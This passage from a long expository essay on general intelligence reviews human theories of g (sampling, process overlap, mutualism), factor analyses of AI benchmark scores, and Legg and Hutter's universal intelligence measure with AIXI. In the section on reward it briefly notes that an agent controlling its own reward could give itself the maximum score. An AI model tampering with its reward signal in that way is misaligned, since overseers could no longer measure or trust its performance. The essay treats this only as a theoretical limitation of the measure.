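This is true whatever makes the tests correlate, and the figure gets closer to 1 as the batteries get longer.

The main objection to the common-cause view is that researchers have not identified the cause after a century of searching. Many candidates are related to g, but none matches it. Brain size, for instance, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults. Another difficulty is that average scores and the general factor can move in opposite directions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, which compares Austrian test-takers from 2005, 2011 and 2018, reports rising scores and a weakening positive manifold. If the gains came from an increase in a single shared resource, it is not clear why the tests would have become less closely related.

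### Many small processes

Spearman took the proportions in his correlation tables as proof of a general factor. Godfrey Thomson refuted this with dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). He imagined ten tests that depended on 145 factors, each represented by a die. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. A boy's score on a test was the total of the dice that counted towards it.

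Thomson and some students threw 5,220 dice to produce test results for an imaginary class of 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's criterion, in which a value close to 1 indicated a general factor, and got an average of 1.04. Thomson also calculated that distinguishing his table from one with a real general factor would take more than a thousand subjects. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. Thomson had, but his point was that Spearman's method could not detect such an arrangement. He left open whether general ability was real.

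In his later *sampling theory*, the overlaps arise by chance. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 independent processes, or "bonds", that each test draws on 300 of them at random, and that a score is the sum of their strengths. Two tests will share about 30% of 300 processes, or 90. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared processes divided by the geometric mean of the numbers used:

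90 / √(300 × 300) = 0.3

Four such tests give approximately the table we started with, and factor analysis would again attribute 30% of each test's variance to a common factor. But only about eight of the 1,000 processes contribute to all four tests. With ten tests, the expected number falls to 0.006, so almost certainly no process would contribute to all of them. More generally, *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that two tests that draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the processes have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). A test that draws on more of the processes therefore has a higher loading on g.

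Tredoux thinks this explains much less than Thomson supposed. He argues that if every bond can contribute to any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has merely cut g into parts. He also argues that hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, so a mind needs something to organise the work, and adding more bonds would not be enough. The second argument is serious for anyone who takes the bonds as a literal account of thinking. The first is less convincing. A person with a thousand unrelated strengths differs from a person with one large strength, even if their totals are equal, and the difference matters to anyone looking for g in the brain or trying to increase it. The first argument also doesn't apply to the 1916 dice, none of which counted towards more than half the tests.

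The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised more empirical objections, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they ought to draw on few processes. Scanning a display and scanning one's memory correlate strongly even though they seem unrelated, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to widely shared processes should impair many at once.

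*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* doubts that all of these findings are robust. Even if they are, they are evidence mainly against purely random sampling. Thomson's dice included many factors specific to one test, and losing those would cause the kind of isolated impairment that Jensen and Eysenck describe. The comparisons between tests also rely on guesses about which tests use similar processes. A defender of sampling can always revise those guesses, so the theory is hard to refute unless it specifies the processes. Test scores alone may not settle the dispute, because *Measuring mental capacity* finds a modern version of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply very different accounts of the brain.

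### Executive bottlenecks

In their *process overlap theory*, published in 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway made Thomson's idea more specific. They proposed that most tests share the *executive* processes that keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, tests of all kinds draw on these processes, so their scores correlate. Tests with similar content also share specialised processes, which makes their scores correlate more strongly with each other. The theory doesn't require any single process to be used in every test.

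Thomson's bonds simply add up, but strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another, so a weak process limits performance on the whole task. If a puzzle requires both staying focused and rotating a shape correctly, someone who stays focused half the time can't solve it more than 50% of the time, even with perfect spatial skill. For someone who stays focused 95% of the time, success depends mostly on spatial skill. This would explain why correlations between tests are stronger among people with lower scores, which simple addition does not predict. It also fits the close relationship between g, fluid ability and working memory.

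Direct tests of the theory have been less encouraging. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, reanalysed data from 237 young adults. They measured how well people ignored distractions, switched between tasks and removed outdated information from memory, and used statistical models to separate these skills from general speed. The executive factors had only small and inconsistent correlations with fluid ability, between 0.02 and −0.22. Those for general speed were somewhat stronger, from −0.17 to −0.36. (The signs are mostly negative because longer response times go with lower reasoning scores.)

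The theory implies that different kinds of attention explain different parts of g, but Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) did not find this in the 228 people they studied for *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. Selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions were all related to g, but through the same shared variance, about a quarter of the total. Statistically removing their influence hardly changed the correlations between the intelligence tests. Troche and colleagues consider it premature to reject the theory, since other executive processes might do better. Both studies measured attention by response times, and a broader set of measures could give a different answer. For now, the evidence supports the general idea of overlap better than it supports Kovacs and Conway's choice of processes.

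### Abilities that help one another grow

Each of these explanations assumes that tests correlate because they have something in common when people take them. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed instead that separate abilities come to correlate during childhood because each helps the others to develop. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They call this *mutualism*, after the relationship between species that benefit one another, and adapt an equation from ecology:

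dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The sum runs over all the abilities j other than i. The level of ability i is xᵢ, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability finishes at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

In one simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each, with every Mᵢⱼ equal to 0.05. The limits were uncorrelated: a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. Even so, the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. Solving the equation for these values shows why. The final level of each ability is proportional to

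Kᵢ + 0.2 × (K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₆)

The second term is the same for all of a person's abilities, so people with a slightly higher total do better at everything. Two people can reach the same total in different ways, one through memory and the other through language, and the total doesn't correspond to any single resource that a brain scan could find. When the researchers made the links stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the results had four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like the CHC hierarchy.

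Mutualism also explains a fact about development that most theories of g ignore. Test performance in the first three years of life barely predicts performance at 18, but by age 11 the relationship is strong. In the model, early levels reflect starting points that soon stop mattering, and the limits affect performance only later. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that if abilities become linked through growth, the general factor should be weak in small children, but it appears to be stable from about age three. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* cites a reply that disputes Gignac's premise.

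Another worry is that practice at one skill usually does little for unrelated skills. This doesn't rule out the model, which needs only weak links between skills and works even if many are missing and a few are negative. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* also cites some direct support for the model, in the form of evidence that growth in vocabulary helps people improve at reasoning about abstract figures, and vice versa. Experiments that improve one ability and then measure the other would be more convincing, since some third influence might drive growth in both.

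Such experiments are also the best hope of telling the explanations apart, because a mutualism model with equal links and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same correlations. If g is a common cause, teaching someone vocabulary should leave their reasoning unchanged, but if abilities support one another, it should eventually improve their reasoning a little, especially in children. Both explanations could be partly right. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* combines the rival mechanisms by proposing that abilities help one another grow, that each test draws on several abilities, and that a few central abilities, such as working memory, have more influence than the rest.

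## Whether AI systems have a general factor

Factor analysis works on any table of scores, so researchers can apply it to AI by using models instead of people and benchmarks instead of psychological tests. If the models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at history and programming, there is a positive manifold among models.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac and a co-author have proposed that "AGI" should refer to this pattern rather than to a human level of ability. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, defend the proposal by arguing that general intelligence in people shows up at every level of ability. On this view, a population of weak models could have AGI if some were better than others at everything, but a single superhuman machine could not, because calculating a correlation requires several test-takers.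 Few people who argue about AGI mean anything like this. If a group of models has a general factor, one scale can rank them fairly well, even if all of them are incompetent.

### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first such analysis. It used the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. But there were almost as many tasks as models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which psychologists usually want at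 least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and kept 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the CHC hierarchy, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. The best-fitting statistical model had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading, rather than a separate factor for each of the four abilities.

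Some of this strength comes from the tests. Luck weakens correlations less when tests are long, and half of these had 300 questions or more. The six shortest correlated with one another at 0.63 on average. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests and three scores for specialised knowledge that correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. But even the verbal tests in a standard human battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect acquired knowledge more than intelligence.

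The two results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues found that their three factors correlated at between 0.22 and 0.51, and correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as they do in the CHC hierarchy. Their battery also included pure next-word prediction. Ilić and Gignac's did not, so a factor that depends on that kind of task could not have appeared in their results.

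### Larger and later samples

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares benchmarks by rank correlation, which depends only on how two benchmarks rank the models. The median correlation across its pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same category.

Because of this agreement, the group publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

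score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which implies WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

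The index assumes a single dimension, so it is evidence for one only if it fits the data. It fits fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, and chose one for simplicity.

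Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score highly on it are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

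*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a larger first factor. It explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The researchers take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

A general factor could also weaken as models change. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute groups models by release date and calculates the first component for each period. His four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

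| Release period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In 2023, every company was training larger models on more text, but they later added tools, specialised training in programming, and long chains of reasoning before each answer.

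The 64% rests on only four models, far too few for the last row of the table to be more than weak evidence. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance alone would produce. Even with seven models, the shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four. A comparison using five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence. It shows a fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, but each period has only seven models. Saturation could also explain the decline. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between their scores become small and partly accidental, which weakens correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

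### Time, size and shared weaknesses

A strong factor can also appear when the skills have nothing to do with one another. Suppose that developers work on two unrelated skills, and that models get better at both every year. A model's score on each skill is the sum of a trend T, which depends only on its release date, and an independent part. Across all releases, T has a variance of 9 and each independent part has a variance of 1. The two scores then have a covariance of 9 and a variance of 10 each, so their correlation is

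9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9

Models released at the same time have the same T and differ only in the independent parts, so the correlation among them is about zero. With ten such skills, the first component across all releases would account for 91% of the variance, but it would measure little except release date.

Real benchmarks show much of this effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover a long period, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 at almost anything. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. After he subtracted the trend, the first component still explained 77% of the variance across 19 models, down from 90%. In the imaginary case, the first component's share for five benchmarks would have dropped to not much more than 20%. Time therefore seems to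 explain some of the factor, but not most of it. However, subtracting a straight line may not remove the whole trend if progress on all the benchmarks sped up and slowed down together.

A model's size, meaning the number of its adjustable settings, could have a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. Kearns argues that this factor largely reflects size. When he included size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, he found three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

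Kearns's own results only partly support this argument. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from the puzzle scores, their average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. He also tried the S-shaped curve without including size, and the dominant factor split in almost the same way, so the split seems to come from the curve.

Even if model size explained the whole factor, the factor would still reflect a real common cause, of a kind that psychologists have failed to find for g. Developers can test the effect of size by changing it. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment with four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, in which larger versions generally did better across 27 benchmarks. But size may not improve scores through a single general ability. Extra capacity could help a model learn chemistry and programming through entirely separate processes.

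An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, cannot contribute to a factor, and the same is true of people. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival evaluation method, considers this a basic flaw in applying factor analysis to a population that changes every few months. The team also thinks it is inconsistent to say both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they have a *jagged profile*, meaning abilities far above the human level in some tasks and below it in others.

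The two claims are compatible, however. If every model scored 40 points higher on chemistry than on visual puzzles, the gap would not affect a factor analysis, which starts by subtracting the average score on each benchmark. The models could therefore have a perfect general factor and all be jagged in the same way.

The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each ability every question demands, and works out from a model's answers what level of demand it can meet. The team tested these profiles on unfamiliar tasks with 15 models. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of a correct answer 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's profile also doesn't change when new models appear, unlike its score on the Epoch index. But the team chose the number 18, so the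 method cannot show how many abilities there really are.

### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and improving one does not improve the others. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities and the scores still rise together.

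The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo's skill at Go did not transfer to other tasks. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. The Claude dimension is slight evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that companies spend on training data for particular industries. This spending would seem unnecessary if one ability governed performance on every task, although training on such data might help with other tasks too.

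Trade-offs between skills would be stronger evidence, but the average correlation that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports is not evidence of one. After Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of others. Removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so the five remainders for each model must add up to about zero, and if some are positive, others must be negative. Even if the five skills were unrelated, the remaining correlations would average about −0.25. The differences between pairs may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated at 0.59.

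Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained them to do. In a deep world, the results should follow the general factor, but in a contingent world there is no reason to expect this. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which could bias the choice of tests.

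Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this kind of test. They gave ten models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard measure of fluid ability in people, in which the test-taker works out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. Across the models, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. This is weak evidence for a contingent world, because a correlation from so few models is very imprecise, and some models misread the pictures, so they may have failed before any reasoning began. When the researchers averaged the matrices with tests of spatial memory and of adapting to changed rules, the combined score correlated with the ordinary benchmarks at 0.86.

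An experiment would be more convincing than further correlations. Developers could take several copies of one model, train each on a different skill, and see whether the untrained skills improve. The answer matters for predicting progress. If models improve across the board only because companies work on each ability separately, then, as Epoch AI points out, that improvement can continue only while companies have the money to do so.

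### Putting people on the same scale

A ranking of only AI models cannot show how they compare with people. In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, and found that one axis was not enough to compare models and people.

Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI benchmark but score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite. In the index's formula, whichever test-taker has the higher C has the higher predicted score on every benchmark, so no pair of C values can fit a person who beats a model on the puzzles but loses to it on the science questions. The same reversal can happen within one test. Haznitrama and colleagues report that people average 81% on the picture matrices but only about 44% on a version made of letters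 and symbols, whereas models generally do better on the symbols.

The extended index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. A benchmark score depends on a sum of the four, weighted differently for each benchmark, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs all of a benchmark's skills at once to do well, as with the bottlenecks in process overlap theory, but the calculation did not converge.

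They named the four axes after the benchmarks most closely aligned with them. "Fluid intelligence" comes from abstract puzzles, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" from science and mathematics questions, "agentic capabilities" from long tasks such as freelance projects, and "legacy QA" from older question-and-answer tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on the science axis, although the researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. On the agentic axis, models had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, so the experts may no longer be ahead. People were also ahead on the legacy axis, but nobody had run its defining benchmarks on recent models.

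The results depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit the scores equally well. When the researchers fitted the model to the scores alone, repeated runs produced different axes. They therefore added two *priors*, which are assumptions that favour some answers before the data are considered. The first required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. With this prior alone, the runs still produced different axes. The second treated each new model in a family as likely to be better than the one before it. With both priors, all ten runs found the same four axes.

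Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence, so even that comparison remains unsettled.

The priors also assume part of the pattern that would suggest a general factor. If experts cannot be worse than generalists at anything, and newer AI systems are expected to be better than older ones, the four abilities will tend to rise together whatever the scores are. The four-axis model is therefore poor evidence about how closely the abilities are related, but it is much stronger evidence that one axis is too few. It predicted scores that the researchers had held back far better than the one-axis version did, and most of the improvement remained without the priors.

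## Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's formal definition

The model rankings in the last section depend on which benchmarks researchers chose, and the factors also depend on which models took them. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that avoids both choices. In principle, it tests a single agent on every task that a computer could set, and gives simpler tasks more weight. They call the result *universal intelligence*:

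Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all the environments μ it might be in. V is how well the agent does in an environment, and K is how complex the environment is.

### The parts of the formula

The agent π is a rule that uses everything that has happened so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The formula puts no limit on how the agent works, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

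The environment μ is a similar rule that gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. Legg and Hutter's example is a game of repeated tosses of two coins, in which the player guesses the number of heads each time and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best agent always guesses one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The sum includes only *computable* environments, those whose probabilities a program could calculate. The coin game qualifies even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics falls outside this class.

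V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. This total could be infinite because the interaction may never end. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The more usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a fixed factor, such as 0.95, for every step of delay. But an agent then has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

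The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and continues with 58.

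Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Choosing each bit of a program by coin flip produces any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so Υ is roughly the reward an agent can expect in an environment generated by a random program.

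Complexity and difficulty are different properties of an environment. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Even a short program can define a hard task, such as finding the prime factors of enormous numbers.

### A toy case

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

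| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/256), or about 0.19, and would need at least 0.79 in every environment to catch up. This result is awkward for a measure of general ability, and it occurs because environment A has 79% of the total weight. The full list of environments spreads the weight more widely, unless the reference machine has very short programs for a few of them.

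Deep Blue's skill at chess adds little to its score, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a program that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because such a program can exploit simple patterns in many environments. A program that also remembers earlier steps ranks higher, and one that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. These rankings are sensible, but they cover only very simple agents. Legg and Hutter admit that more complex agents are usually hard to rank, and that they do not know how well a person would score.

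### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each a starting probability proportional to its weight. In the toy case, these probabilities would be 79% for A, 20% for B and 1% for C.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating hypotheses that its history contradicts. If its first observation were impossible in A but certain in B and C, the probabilities would become 94% for B and 6% for C. AIXI then finds the way of acting with the highest expected total reward over the remaining hypotheses, takes the first action, and repeats the process after the next observation. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the expected reward already includes the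 benefit of experiments that are likely to reveal how to get more reward later.

AIXI maximises Υ by construction, because Υ is a weighted average of rewards and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

The agent with the best average performance can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better there than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. This is true of an AIXI with no experience. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, emphasises that AIXI is a method of learning. A fair comparison with a trained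 model would first give AIXI the same training data.

A deeper limitation is that no computer can run AIXI. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI agent. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for both.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. Chess, for example, is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters K by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter therefore call K nearly independent of the machine. A few bits hardly matter for an object a trillion digits long, but K appears in an exponent in Υ, so a difference of c bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2ᶜ.

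Suppose another machine swaps the complexities of A and C in the toy case, so that A takes 8 bits and C takes 2. The weight of A falls from 1/4 to 1/256, which lowers the specialist's score from 0.25 to about 0.004, while the generalist still scores 0.19. Shifting the two complexities by six bits therefore reverses the ranking, even though the agents are the same.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such reversals can be almost total. They describe an environment where the agent's first action leads either to maximum reward forever ("heaven") or to zero reward forever ("hell"). They then construct a reference machine that assigns this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. An agent whose first action leads to heaven scores more than 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores less than 0.001. AIXI therefore scores less than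 0.001 if the environment is set up so that the action AIXI would choose leads to hell.

A more elaborate environment sends the agent to hell if it ever departs from a particular program. With enough weight on this environment, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The same kind of environment can also mislead AIXI. If AIXI takes its starting probabilities from such a machine, it will follow almost any program, however foolish, as long as the program earns a little reward. It never departs from the program, so it never learns that hell isn't real. Measured with an ordinary machine, its score can be close to the lowest possible.

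Pure prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees the consequences only of the actions it takes. A bad choice of machine therefore causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes.

Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and Legg and Hutter expected that simple machines would rank highly capable agents in much the same way. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt was to derive a stable set of probabilities over machines from how easily they imitate one another, but no such set exists. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement may also exclude few rigged machines, because one that leaves 0.1% of the weight for ordinary environments needs only about 10 extra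 bits to run ordinary programs.

The proof undermines Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure depends on no subjective criteria. A universal intelligence score means little unless the machine is specified. The proof does not show, however, that the machines people would actually choose give very different scores.

### Why simple environments should count for more

Even if researchers agree on a reference machine, the weights still need a justification. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that simple and complex things coexist, as when elementary particles combine to form molecules, planets and galaxies. They also ask why scientists should choose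 a single hypothesis when they could make predictions from all the plausible ones.

Some of this criticism does not apply to Legg and Hutter's version of the principle. AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits its history rather than choosing one. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen the machine. The example of galaxies is not decisive, because a short program containing a few physical laws might generate a very complicated universe.

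The central objection remains that halving the weight for each extra bit is an assumption about which environments matter. Legg and Hutter support it mainly by observing that people consider Occam's razor rational. The weights of very complex environments must become tiny under any scheme, because only finitely many programs have any given length and the weights must add up to a finite total. But this does not determine how fast the weights should fall or how to rank the simplest environments, which contribute much of the score. If simple hypotheses were not usually better guides to the real world, a high Υ would be poor evidence that an agent could succeed in it. Legg and Hutter's unequal weights do avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, which would apply if they averaged uniformly over all problems.

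### Reward and the cost of computation

Legg and Hutter define success by reward because an examiner cannot explain a goal in words to every possible machine. Animal researchers have the same problem and use food as a reward. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing a goal, but consider such intelligence unobservable and of no practical consequence.

This reply doesn't cover agents that pursue something other than reward. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that uses the same hypotheses and plans just as well, but tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest score of any agent, far below the score of an agent that acts at random. Υ therefore measures motivation as well as ability, and a low score could mean that an agent is incompetent or that it isn't pursuing the reward. The measure also depends on keeping the reward out of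 the agent's control. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate system for judging success.

The formula also does not penalize computation. The environment waits for each action, so an agent can think for a century before every move without lowering its score. A gigantic lookup table like Block's can also score very well. Leike and Hutter show that a computable agent can get as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table, provided that more distant rewards count for less and less.

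Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, saying they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient, as long as it solves a huge range of problems. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. The example is a good reason not to divide an agent's intelligence score by the resources it uses, but a weaker reason to ignore time, since a correct answer that arrives after a century is usually worthless. Environments in this framework cannot penalise delay, because the agent's thinking time does not affect what happens.

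### Turning the definition into a test

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every regularity. This defence is reasonable, but any actual score depends on the approximation used.

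The easiest approximation is a finite list of weighted tasks, which *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses to study energy efficiency. But someone has to choose the tasks and weights, a choice the original measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, kept closer to the formula by generating environments at random. They used BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols, and added an instruction for producing random symbols. Short programs come up more often, so they did not need to calculate K. Since no method can always tell whether a program will stop, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation between two actions. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

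They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 interactions, the agents ranked in the expected order. Random choice scored lowest, and a program that tracked only the average reward of each action scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation, scored higher, and a computable approximation to AIXI scored highest. The approximation lost its advantage in shorter runs, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. More planning raised the approximation's score.

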